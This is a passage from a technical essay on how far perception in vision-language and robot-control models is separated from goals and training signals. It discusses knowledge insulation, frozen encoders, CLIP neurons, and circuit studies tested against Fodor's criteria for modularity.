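Colour was the only category with no loss. Kachaev and colleagues think this is because colour is useful for controlling a robot and appears throughout the demonstrations, while traffic signs do not. But one model answered a question and the other had to act, which weakens the comparison. The researchers chose an object that the robot could always grasp, so poor grasping can't explain the loss, but OpenVLA might still recognise a traffic sign and fail to connect it with the movement.

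Their probe avoids this problem because it requires no action. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on another 1,400 demonstrations and trained a linear classifier on its visual features to recognise 100 kinds of object from ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 79.88% to 77.48%. OpenVLA had already been trained on robot data, so this drop excludes any accuracy lost during that earlier training. It is also much smaller than the drops in the carrot test, which suggests that most of the visual information remained available. When the researchers added a loss term that kept the features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model, accuracy rose to 82.13%.

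Other evidence of damage is more qualitative. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) presents two-dimensional plots in which the encoders' visual representations deteriorate after direct training on robot actions. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports, based on probes of the robot model π0, that the model steadily lost its inherited semantic structure during such training. Models that kept more of this structure performed better in unfamiliar situations. The probes measured how the model represents actions and their purposes, so they don't show that its vision encoder got worse.

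*PriorVLA* (2026) gives examples in which a robot model answered simple questions about pictures coherently before training on a new task, but gave unreadable answers afterward. The model may have lost much of its vision, or only the ability to answer in words. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), models trained on a narrow counting task also began to give distorted captions. The models still identified the boots in a picture of boots, and their captions recovered after training on a different task. The study attributes the apparent forgetting mainly to a shift in the models' outputs. A tester should therefore probe a model's visual features directly before concluding that robot training has damaged its vision.

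### Agents that learn only from reward

Supervised training and preference training teach a model which answers to give. An agent that learns by trial and error has a goal in a stricter sense, because it learns to predict and obtain reward. If such an agent learns to see from scratch, it might represent a coin as a round yellow object or merely as something good to reach.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examined an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids hazards to reach a coin. The researchers found visual features that responded to recognisable things, including coins, enemies and obstacles, and traced how each affected the agent's prediction of future reward. They then edited the weights to blind the agent to particular hazards. The edited agents failed more often because of those hazards but otherwise behaved largely the same. This suggests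 that the agent's vision had separate parts for different objects, rather than a single signal for good or bad.

But in CoinRun a coin is always good and an enemy always bad, so a feature that responds to coins could represent their appearance, their value or both. Two equally harmful hazards provide a better test, since an agent that represented only value would not need to distinguish them. The researchers could blind the agent to one hazard without affecting its response to the others, which is some evidence that it represented more than value.

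A more direct test would be to train two agents on the same levels, one gaining points for red gems and losing them for blue, and the other the reverse. A probe trained to recognise red gems in the first agent can't be applied directly to the second, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently. The tester could instead add a third kind of gem worth the same as the red one in the first agent's game. If a probe can tell those two apart as well as it can tell red from blue, the agent represents more than reward. If it can distinguish only gems of different value, the reward has shaped what the agent can see. An untrained copy of the network should be the control, since even random weights preserve some differences in colour.

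## Choosing how much separation to build in

Developers who want to protect a model's vision during further training can limit which training signals reach the perceptual subsystem. The strictest limit is freezing, which keeps a component's weights fixed while the rest of the model learns. These limits only control influence during training. Even with a frozen encoder, a goal stated before the image can change the image tokens in the backbone, so prompt order and the attention mask remain separate choices.

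### Five options

The table runs from the strictest option to the loosest.

| Option | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder throughout | Any effect of later objectives on the encoder | Changes in the backbone, and gaps from the encoder's original training | The encoder can't learn details that a new task needs |
| Freeze the encoder and early backbone layers for one phase | Changes to those layers during that phase | Later layers, and every layer once the phase ends | The later layers have to absorb all the new learning |
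| Stop selected gradients | The effect of one loss on the protected weights | The effect of every other loss | The backbone needs a substitute loss to learn the task |
| Mix in captions | Nothing | Everything | Extra data and computation |
| Train everything together | Nothing | Everything | The highest risk of losing earlier abilities |

Suppose a company trains a model to control a fruit-picking robot, using demonstrations in which every strawberry is red. Training on these demonstrations doesn't reward the encoder for recording blue, so it may lose that information. Freezing the encoder preserves whatever it already records about blue, while also training it on captions that mention blue objects rewards it for continuing to record the color. Stopping the gradient from one loss prevents that loss from changing the encoder, but another loss based on the same demonstrations could still change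 it.

### Frozen and trained encoders

Early vision-language models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, commonly froze the vision encoder, but the Qwen team later trained the encoder jointly with the language model before freezing it. Joint training also made the SigLIP2 encoders more useful to a new language model.

An encoder can also leave out details that no later component can supply. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three kinds of visual puzzle: reading text hidden in a larger scene, characters distorted in three dimensions, and figures in the dot patterns used to test for colour blindness. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the model solved on the first attempt.

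| Parts trained | Hidden text | Distorted characters | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language backbone only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Projector only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Encoder and projector | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

The model learned the puzzles only when its encoder could change, so freezing the encoder would have kept it inadequate for the task. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the encoder had memorised patterns specific to the puzzles. Developers who train an encoder for a new kind of image should test it on several visual styles.

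Complete freezing is also difficult in robot training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot model with a frozen backbone scored 0% because the pretrained representations lacked information the robot needed. The frozen backbone included the language model as well as the encoder, so the result does not show that freezing the encoder alone would fail.

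### How knowledge insulation works

Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence wanted the backbone to learn about robot control without the damage they had observed when training it together with a new component. Their method, knowledge insulation, stops the gradient of one loss from reaching the backbone and uses another loss to train it.

The new component is an action expert, a network of 300 million parameters that produces continuous robot movements. A language model can instead output movements as tokens, but this is slow; the earlier model π0-FAST took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. An action expert is faster, but it starts with random weights, so if the whole model trains together, the expert's early errors change the backbone too.

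Knowledge insulation trains the backbone to predict movements as tokens and the expert to produce the same movements as continuous values. The expert learns by flow matching, which teaches it to turn random noise into a sequence of actions. Its loss is

L(action) = ‖*ω* − *a* − *f*(*τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*)‖²,

where *a* is a recorded sequence of 50 actions, *ω* is noise, *τ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each the expert receives, and *f* is the expert's prediction of *ω* − *a*. When the robot is in use, the expert starts from noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it reaches a usable sequence.

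The expert gets information about the picture and the instruction by attending to the backbone's tokens in each layer. With the subscript *b* for the backbone and *a* for the action expert, one attention head computes

[*P*ₐb, *P*ₐₐ] = softmax([*Q*ₐ sg(*K*b)ᵀ, *Q*ₐ*K*ₐᵀ] + *A*),

*E*ₐ = *P*ₐb sg(*V*b) + *P*ₐₐ*V*ₐ.

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *A* is the mask. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. *P*ₐb contains the weights from the expert's tokens to backbone tokens, *P*ₐₐ contains the weights among the expert's own tokens, and *E*ₐ is the resulting mixture. The stop-gradient function, sg, leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero during training. The expert therefore receives the same information as without sg, but its errors can't pass back through *K*b or *V*b.

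The result for the backbone's tokens is *E*b = *P*bb*V*b, which contains nothing from the expert because the mask prevents backbone tokens from attending to the expert's tokens. The mask also prevents the expert from attending to the action tokens, which would reveal the movements it is learning to produce.

Let *θ*b stand for all the backbone's weights, including those of the vision encoder. These weights can affect the action loss only through the keys and values that the expert reads, so by the chain rule

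∂L(action)/∂*θ*b = Σ [(∂L(action)/∂*K*b)(∂*K*b/∂*θ*b) + (∂L(action)/∂*V*b)(∂*V*b/∂*θ*b)],

where the sum runs over the layers. The stop-gradient sets the first factor in each product to zero. The expert's other inputs are the noisy actions and *τ*, which don't depend on the backbone's weights. Every term is therefore zero, and so is the whole gradient.

For example, suppose a backbone weight *w* is 1.5 and its input is 2, so it produces a value of 3. The expert multiplies this value by an attention weight of 0.5 and by its own weight *u*, which is 1. It predicts 1.5, but the correct answer is 2.5. Because 0.5 × 2 = 1, the loss simplifies to (*uw* − 2.5)². Its derivative is −2 for *w* and −3 for *u*. Ordinary training with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise *w* to 1.7 and *u* to 1.3. With the stop-gradient, the derivative for *w* is 0, so *w* stays at 1.5 while *u* still rises to 1.3.

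### Why this is partial isolation

Without another loss, the stop-gradient would leave the backbone as poorly prepared for robot control as a frozen one. Driess and colleagues therefore recommend using the stop-gradient only if the backbone also learns to predict actions as tokens. The gradient from that prediction task can reach the whole backbone, including the encoder.

Both losses are computed from the same recorded movements. If the demonstrations never require the robot to detect blue, the token loss does no more than the continuous loss to make the encoder preserve information about blue. Knowledge insulation protects the backbone from the errors of an untrained network, but the developer's aim of reproducing the demonstrations still shapes the backbone.

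It also does not stop instructions from affecting perception at inference time. The prefix mask in PaliGemma, the model's backbone, means the instruction "pick up the red strawberry" can change how the backbone represents the picture, even though the continuous action loss never changed the backbone's weights.

### What the barrier improved

Driess and colleagues tested their models on real robots and in simulation. The original π0, which has an action expert but no token loss or stop-gradient, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The token loss, rather than the stop-gradient, probably accounts for most of this difference, because π0-FAST, which has only the token loss, trained about as quickly as the insulated model. Using both losses increased the computation per training step by about 20%, but the faster learning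 outweighed this. Once trained, π0-FAST took twice as long as the insulated model to clear the table.

The researchers measured the effect of the stop-gradient by training an otherwise identical model without it. This model followed instructions less well and performed significantly worse when it had to put named objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar setting. But on other tasks, models trained without the stop-gradient could follow instructions well if they also learned from captions and questions about pictures. General vision-language data may therefore provide some of the same protection.

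The random starting weights seem to be part of the problem. A model that reused the backbone's weights to generate continuous actions, and added only small new layers, followed instructions better than π0.

The evidence on generalization is mixed. General vision-language data was especially important when a robot had to move objects not seen in training. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09, so the advantage over π0 is uncertain. On the longer simulated tasks in LIBERO, the insulated model scored 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. The main real-robot comparisons used only ten attempts per task for each model.

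*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a similarly limited benefit from mixing in web data for the related model π0.5. The web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot demonstrations, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

All of these results measure behaviour, so without probes of the image features they can't show whether insulation protected vision.

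### Later uses of insulation

In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) tested insulation while training π0.5 to control a two-armed robot. They trained versions with and without insulation, and with and without subtask training, which teaches the model to predict its next step in words. They scored each version on six tasks in two ways, the second stricter than the first.

| Subtask training | Knowledge insulation | First score | Stricter score |
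|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72.6 | 28.0 |
| Yes | No | 67.6 | 24.7 |
| No | Yes | 67.1 | 26.0 |
| No | No | 59.1 | 17.3 |

Insulation improved both averages, and by more when the model had no subtask training, but the results varied between tasks. With subtask training, the insulated model did worse on a towel task, scoring 72.0 and 32.0 compared with 86.0 and 44.0 without insulation. The stricter scores on single tasks are all multiples of 4, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If so, insulation produced 5 more successes in 150 attempts with subtask training and 13 more without it. The smaller difference could easily be chance. π0.5 had already learned to use an action expert, so insulation may have had less early disruption to prevent.

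*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used insulation for simulated laboratory work. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict action tokens, then added an action expert that received a copy of that model's final vectors through a stop-gradient. LabVLA completed 71.1% of familiar tasks and 70.0% of altered ones, compared with 63.3% and 63.2% for π0. The two models also differed in their backbones and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of insulation. Ren and colleagues report that training the backbone directly on the action loss made its representations less reliable, but they give no figures.

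In LabVLA, the image comes before the instruction. If the model keeps Qwen3-VL's usual causal mask, the instruction can't change the image tokens, but a token for the robot's current position can, because it comes before the image. Two robot models can therefore both use knowledge insulation but differ in whether the goal can influence perception at inference time.

### Protecting the early layers

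*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes VLAct, a backbone that protects early processing differently. During a long phase of robot training, its developers froze the whole vision encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers, while the upper layers learned from robot demonstrations mixed with captions. They then unfroze everything and fine-tuned the model for particular tasks.

This protection improved later performance by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks, and by 3.4% on tasks for a two-armed robot. These figures combine the effects of freezing the encoder and the early language layers, so either may have mattered more. The encoder could still change during fine-tuning, so the final model's vision is not isolated from its last training objective. Captions helped more than the other kinds of vision-language data the developers tried mixing in, perhaps because they describe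 objects, attributes and positions together.

VLAct also handles the action loss differently from knowledge insulation. Its developers found that action tokens taught the backbone the coarse structure of movements but lost fine details of timing and size, so they let gradients from continuous actions reach the upper layers. A backbone trained with one kind of action component worked well with that kind but poorly with two others, which suggests that its features had specialised. To reduce this, the developers trained the backbone with three kinds at once.

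Driess and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with these findings. In their method, the expert can learn fine movement without the backbone representing it. Training copies of the same backbone with each method and then probing them would show which method better preserves vision.

### Encoders that receive the question

The methods above assume that the encoder should be protected. A rival view is that the user's question should influence the encoder, because a general-purpose representation may leave out details that matter for a particular task.

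*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* describes such an encoder, called LIVE, built by researchers at Google. A frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, which is fed into the vision encoder alongside the image patches. The vision encoder learns to produce a vector close to that of the correct answer. For training, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write roughly 16.4 million questions and answers about ImageNet pictures.

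In one example, LIVE was shown an apple with a label reading "iPod". Its attention went to the label when prompted for the text and to the apple when prompted for the fruit. LIVE also scored 76.3% on MMVP, a test that uses pairs of similar pictures to expose visual errors. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 42.0%, and an ordinary SigLIP encoder of similar size 37.0%.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the particular question. In a test with a smaller version of LIVE, replacing the specific questions with "Caption the image" reduced its MMVP score only from 69.5% to 65.1%. Replacing the detailed answers with category names, and asking only for the category, reduced the score to 54.7%. Training on detailed answers therefore seems to have mattered more than giving the encoder the question.

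Replacing the specific question with the neutral request had a far larger effect on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, where it reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 13.1%. LIVE answers by matching its vector to possible answers, and without the question it has no basis for producing a vector for the strawberry's colour rather than for the object beside it. The drop therefore shows that LIVE needs the question, but not that the question has to enter the encoder. LLaVA, which gives the question to its language backbone, scored 63.3%, compared with 71.2% for the best version of LIVE. Differences in training data could account for some of that gap.

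None of these tests used a question that contained a false assumption. A tester could show LIVE a blue strawberry, ask "What kind of red fruit is this?", and compare the encoder's output with its output for a question of similar length that doesn't mention colour. If the word "red" moved the output towards red, the user's false belief would be affecting how the encoder represents the image.

### Reasoning after perception

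Gao and colleagues argue more broadly against separation. They argue that encoders trained to match text keep what is easy to put into words and discard exact shapes, positions and connections. A model that starts reasoning only after this stage can't recover those details, however long it reasons.

If two pictures require different answers but produce exactly the same vector, every later component receives the same input for both, so at least one answer must be wrong. But the formal argument assumes that the projector discards geometric differences, which is the point in dispute.

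When only the encoder was trained, the original projector and language backbone could use its new output to answer up to 94% of the puzzles, even though the encoder still processed each picture without receiving the question. The original encoder therefore missed useful details, but its failure does not show that an encoder needs the question to find them. Training may instead have built one fixed goal into the encoder's weights, which would help explain why the improvement did not transfer to new visual styles.

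Gao and colleagues also tested 15 models on these puzzles and on fused Chinese characters. None averaged more than 0.2% correct on the first attempt, but the models were from 2025 or earlier. They accept that the usual design works well for captions and many ordinary questions, but propose an alternative in which the model repeatedly uses its reasoning to query the picture. No existing model fully implements this alternative, so its benefits are untested.

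A model can re-examine an image even if its encoder receives no instructions. To inspect a crack, for example, it can crop the photograph around the crack and send the enlarged image through the same encoder. The goal then selects the input without changing how the encoder processes it, as with Pylyshyn's attention to a location. Gao and colleagues don't consider such tools sufficient, because the model still reasons in language between looks.

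### Modules that people can inspect

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) argues for separate components for vision, sound and language. Developers could inspect each component, trace an error to its source, and replace the faulty part without retraining the others. The proposal also includes feedback through which expectations from a language component can change how lower-level components interpret their input, so it doesn't require perception to be isolated.

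The only experiment in Luthra's paper provides almost no evidence about vision because it used Mistral-7B, a language model that accepts only text. Luthra used sparse autoencoders to describe the model's internal vectors for 200 prompts. She compared one dictionary of 1,024 features with four dictionaries of 256, one for each subject area. For two prompts from the same area, the average overlap between their sets of active features rose from 55.7% with the single dictionary to 71.1% with the separate ones.

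A smaller dictionary might increase overlap because it offers fewer features to choose from. Luthra trained a single dictionary of 256 features as a control but didn't measure its consistency, so the claim that the gain persists at equal size is unsupported. The experiment also changed only the tool used to describe Mistral-7B, not the model itself.

The practical case for separation depends more on design than on this experiment. If an encoder receives only pixels and its weights stay fixed, a tester can check once whether it records a crack, and the result holds for every prompt and any backbone the developer later attaches. With an encoder like LIVE, the tester must repeat the check for different questions, including misleading ones.

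Isolating the encoder makes errors easier to trace, but an isolated encoder can consistently miss a crack that it might find if it received the question. Neither LIVE nor Luthra's experiment measures this trade-off. A direct comparison would train two models that differ only in whether the question enters the encoder or the backbone, and test both with useful, neutral and misleading questions.

### Matching the option to the purpose

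In a knowledge-insulated model, the action loss should not change the backbone. The developer can check this quickly and exactly by running the action loss alone and confirming that its gradient is zero for every backbone weight. Most other failures appear only when the developer probes the image representation or changes the pictures and instructions.

| Purpose | Suitable option | Sign that it has failed |
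|---|---|---|
| Inspecting photographs without influence from the user's expectations | A frozen encoder that receives only pixels, with the picture before any text | The same picture produces different image tokens under different prompts, or probes can't find the relevant detail in the encoder's output |
| Reading a kind of image that the encoder handles poorly | Train the encoder, with captions mixed in | Gains disappear in a new visual style, or probes for older abilities get worse |
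| Adding continuous robot control to a pretrained model | Stop the action expert's gradient and train the backbone on action tokens and general data | The robot ignores instructions that conflict with the usual task, or probes for properties missing from the demonstrations get worse |
| Preparing one backbone for several robots | Freeze the encoder and early layers for one phase, with captions mixed in | The benefit disappears after fine-tuning, or the backbone works with only one kind of action component |
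| Performing one narrow task with plentiful data | Train everything together | Performance falls sharply when objects, backgrounds or instructions change |
| Answering specific questions with a small model | An encoder that receives the question | A false assumption in the question changes the visible property that the model reports |

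## Judging a model against the criteria for modularity

A tester who has traced a model's connections and run the experiments still has to decide whether its perceptual subsystem counts as a module. Six of Fodor's nine features of modules have a usable counterpart in a network. The other three (speed, fixed brain circuitry and a regular course of development) are of little help, because hardware sets a network's speed and developers choose its layout and training schedule.

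| Feature | What would count as passing | Encoder that receives only pixels | Image tokens in the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Information held elsewhere in the model makes no difference to the representation | Pass | Fail when a goal comes before the picture; undecided when nothing does |
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow subject matter | Weak pass | Partial |
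| Mandatory operation | The processing runs whether or not the task needs it | Pass | Mostly pass |
| Limited access from outside | The rest of the model gets the result but not the steps | Pass if only the last layer's output leaves the encoder | Fail |
| Shallow outputs | The results go no further than everyday categories such as "dog" | Mixed | Less likely to pass in deeper layers |
| Characteristic breakdown | Removing some parts destroys one ability and spares the rest | Pass for reading text, in CLIP | Some indirect evidence |

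A system must be encapsulated to be a module in Fodor's sense, even if it meets all the other criteria. By this standard, the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL is modular to an interesting extent, but the processing of image tokens in the model's backbone is not, at least when a goal comes before the image in the input.

### Comparing the encoder with the backbone

The encoder meets the encapsulation criterion because it receives no input from the prompt. The image tokens don't meet it when a goal precedes them, since Song and colleagues detected the goal's effects in them. If nothing precedes the image, the answer depends on whether the backbone's knowledge counts as part of the visual module. Fodor allowed a module its own store of information, but the weights that process image tokens in a given layer also process words there, so facts learned from text are not exclusive to vision. If those facts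 shift the tokens for a blue strawberry towards red, encapsulation fails even with an empty prompt. The experiments so far don't settle whether this happens.

The encoder and the backbone differ more clearly in how much of their processing is accessible from outside. Qwen2.5-VL's backbone receives only the output of the encoder's last layer. Qwen3-VL's backbone also receives features from three depths of the encoder, so it has access to some intermediate steps. Within either backbone, text tokens that follow an image can use the image tokens at every layer, so none of the steps there are hidden from them. A researcher's probe doesn't count as access here, because the criterion concerns what the rest of the model can use.

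Both candidates do well on mandatory operation. The encoder runs in full on every image, and an ordinary backbone applies every layer to every image token. Song and colleagues also found that an instruction to focus on shape barely affected how the model represented colour, so it kept representing a property irrelevant to the instruction. A model that discarded image tokens irrelevant to the question would fail this criterion.

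Domain specificity is harder to judge because a domain can be wide or narrow. Fodor's examples were systems for colour, faces and sentence structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these are narrower than whole senses. An encoder that handles photographs, charts and printed words has a domain closer to all of vision than to any of Fodor's examples.

### What a sealed encoder can still believe

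An encoder that receives no input from the prompt can still contain assumptions learned from captions. The best-known example is CLIP, the caption-trained encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 and many other vision-language models. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines what CLIP's individual neurons respond to.

One neuron in CLIP responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others, according to OpenAI, responded to emotions, famous people or regions of the world. A "finance" neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and researchers made CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple that CLIP misclassified as an iPod because of a handwritten paper note with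 the word "iPod" on it.

Finance is a much less shallow category than "dog" or "chair", so CLIP does poorly on the shallowness criterion. But a neuron that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs might reflect only that the two often occur together, not a concept of finance.

CLIP meets the criterion of encapsulation. Its image encoder receives only pixels, so the link between dollar signs and piggy banks must be in its own weights, which Fodor's definition permits. The definition also permits learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "diachronic modules", which develop differently in different surroundings, as when children acquire different languages. But OpenAI also found a "Middle East" neuron with an association with terrorism. Encapsulation therefore doesn't guarantee perception free of prejudice, because the prejudice can be stored inside the encoder.

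The word "iPod" is in the picture of the mislabelled apple, so reading it is part of seeing the picture correctly. CLIP's mistake is to give the word more weight than the fruit. Doing so would often have helped in training, since captions on the web tend to repeat the words on a package or a sign. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) similarly traces the error to a training objective that teaches the encoder both to see objects and to read, and that entangles the two. The influence therefore comes from training, and no change to the user's prompt can remove it from the encoder's output.

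A tester can look for stored assumptions directly by removing the evidence from the input, for example by removing the colour from a picture. When people look at a grey picture of an object, what the object is seems to affect the colour they report. To test a model in the same way, a tester would train a colour probe on cups, balls and other things with no usual colour, then apply it to the encoder's output for a grey strawberry. The picture has no hue, so if the probe detected red in the strawberry but not in a grey cup, the red would most likely have come from the encoder's weights.

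### Encoders trained without captions

If captions cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to train the encoder on images alone. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) carefully compared the two approaches in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, but their aim was to learn why encoders trained without language usually do worse in vision-language models.

The researchers trained CLIP models on 2 billion web images with captions, and Web-DINO models on the same images without the captions. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the same 8-billion-parameter language model and tested the result on 16 sets of questions. In one experiment, they also filtered the images by how much text appeared in them. All the encoders in the table have 2 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages.

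| Encoder | Training images | All questions | Text and charts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 | 72.2 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 26.8 | 72.8 |
| Web-DINO | Those containing any text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 | 73.0 |
| Web-DINO | Charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 | 70.7 |

An encoder trained without captions outperformed CLIP on questions about text and charts once its training images included enough text and charts. Language still had a small indirect influence, because a vision-language model filtered the training images.

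Fan and colleagues also compared how the encoders arrange pictures with how language models arrange the matching captions. The two arrangements became more alike as the encoders were trained on more pictures, again without captions. An encoder trained without text can therefore still learn associations found in text, because many of them are also present in pictures. For example, web photographs presumably show far more red strawberries than blue ones.

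Models score higher on these benchmarks if they can read text in images, so the scores can't show whether Web-DINO would mistake the apple for an iPod. To find out, a tester could train the same kind of probe on both encoders, using ordinary photographs of fruit and gadgets, and then show them apples with four notes: "iPod", "apple", a meaningless string and a blank. If the "iPod" note caused mistakes only with the encoder trained on captions, the captions would be the likely cause.

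### Taking away the ability to read

Brain injuries sometimes remove the ability to read but leave the rest of vision intact, which is the sort of evidence Fodor had in mind when he made characteristic breakdown a criterion for modularity. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar deficit in CLIP.

CLIP's encoder has a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches and comes to represent the whole picture. The researchers pasted wrong words onto photographs and trained two linear probes on this token at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the encoder, while the word probe's accuracy stayed low in the early layers, then rose steeply in the second half and ended above 99%.

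To find the heads responsible, they added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head the score

T = (attention from the class token to patches with text) / (attention from the class token to all patches),

summed over the photographs. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The researchers then went down the ranking and removed each head's contribution to the class token if doing so improved accuracy on mislabelled pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

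The procedure removed at most 10.1% of heads. Accuracy on mislabelled pictures from ImageNet-100, a set of 100 kinds of object, rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell by less than 1 point. The loss was small partly because of the stopping rule. Tests on other collections are more convincing because the rule didn't use them. Accuracy on those nearly always changed by no more than a point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on aircraft. A full double dissociation would also require removing object recognition while leaving reading intact.

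The result supports characteristic breakdown, but it is evidence against reading and object recognition being encapsulated from each other. The text-reading heads write into the same class token that represents the object, so the model can misclassify an apple when a paper note with another word on it is attached.

It also doesn't carry over directly to vision-language models. Many of them, including Qwen2.5-VL, pass the patch vectors to the backbone and don't use a class token, and Hufe and colleagues did not change the heads' contributions to the patches. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) is more relevant, as it reports that weakening or removing text-related circuits in the encoder made complete vision-language models answer questions about mislabelled pictures more accurately. The models presumably lose some ability to read,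 so a developer would not want this change in a model that has to read street signs.

### Separate circuits for pictures and words

The backbone handles pictures and words with the same layers, but it may use different parts of those layers for each. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They wrote five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

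For each version they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that does most of the work. They estimated how much each component mattered to the answer, kept the most important ones and replaced the output of all the others with values from a prompt with a different answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

F = (D(circuit) − D(none)) / (D(full) − D(none)),

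where D is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose D is 6 for the full model, −2 when every component has been replaced, and 5 when only the circuit is left. Then F is 7/8, or about 88%. The researchers used the smallest circuit that scored above 80%.

The overlap score for two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either, adjusted for chance. If two circuits of 100 components have 30 in common, the raw score is 30/170, or 17.6%. If random circuits of that size scored 5%, the adjusted score would be (0.176 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 13%. The average adjusted score across the three models and five tasks was 18%. It was close to zero for the components that processed the picture or the list, 12% for those that processed the question and 38% for those at the last token, where the answer forms.

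These scores understate how much the circuits overlap, since in my example each circuit shares 30% of its components with the other. Unequal sizes also lower the score, and the circuits for pictures were usually the larger of the two. If one circuit is twice as large as the other, the score can't exceed 50%, even when the larger contains all of the smaller.

A second test avoids this problem by checking whether the parts do the same job. The researchers took the components that process the question in the text version and put them into the picture circuit, and vice versa. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the components at the last token. It fell to the level of random components when they swapped the components that process the picture with those that process the list. So the backbone has parts that work on pictures and can't be replaced by the parts that work on words.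 This is the best evidence that the image tokens get domain-specific processing. It is also indirect evidence for characteristic breakdown, since each circuit keeps most of its task's performance without the other's components.

None of this shows encapsulation, because a head that works only on pictures can still take in information about a goal from text that comes before the picture in the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues did not test for that.

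They did find that image tokens grow more similar to the vectors for matching text as they move through the backbone, mostly after later tokens have drawn on them. Copying image tokens from late layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy on the picture tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between picture and text tasks. The researchers chose the layers that worked best, so the figure may be somewhat high. Some philosophers, including Ned Block, distinguish perception from thought by its format, which they take to be more like a picture than a sentence. If that is the right test, the backbone seems to have no sharp border between perception and thought, because the format changes gradually with depth.

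### Clusters, specialists and separable functions

People who claim to have found modules in a network may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who call a model modular may mean that its units form clusters, with strong connections within each cluster and weak ones between clusters. A tester can measure this without running the network, but a weak connection can still contribute a lot if the signal through it is large. A weight of 0.01 on a signal of 500 contributes 5, while a weight of 1 on a signal of 2 contributes 2.

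People who call a model modular may mean that some of its units are specialists, like CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. But a unit can respond to one kind of thing without being necessary for recognising it, and it may turn out to be less specialised than it seemed. The fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that neuroscientists once thought dealt only with faces, also responds to cars and birds.

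Or they may mean that a function is separable, so that removing some part of the network removes one ability and little else. The text-reading heads in CLIP meet this standard reasonably well. A separable function doesn't need clustered weights, because the parts responsible for it can be scattered across many layers. The neuroscientist Michael Anderson similarly argues that a brain function can be encapsulated and domain-specific even if it has no region of its own.

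In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a method for finding the weights that a given function needs. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask that switches individual weights on or off. They found that ordinary networks often fail to reuse weights and learn the same function again in a different place. The exchangeable question circuits in Nikankin and colleagues' study seem to show the same duplication on a larger scale, since they share few components but do nearly the same job.

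Developers can also encourage modules during training, for instance by penalising weights that connect one group of units to another. Clustered weights are the expected result of this penalty and don't show that the groups have different functions. To test that, someone still has to remove each group and see which abilities suffer. Small weights between groups don't establish encapsulation either, because information can pass through any connection whose weight isn't exactly zero.

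### Whether criteria for minds fit networks

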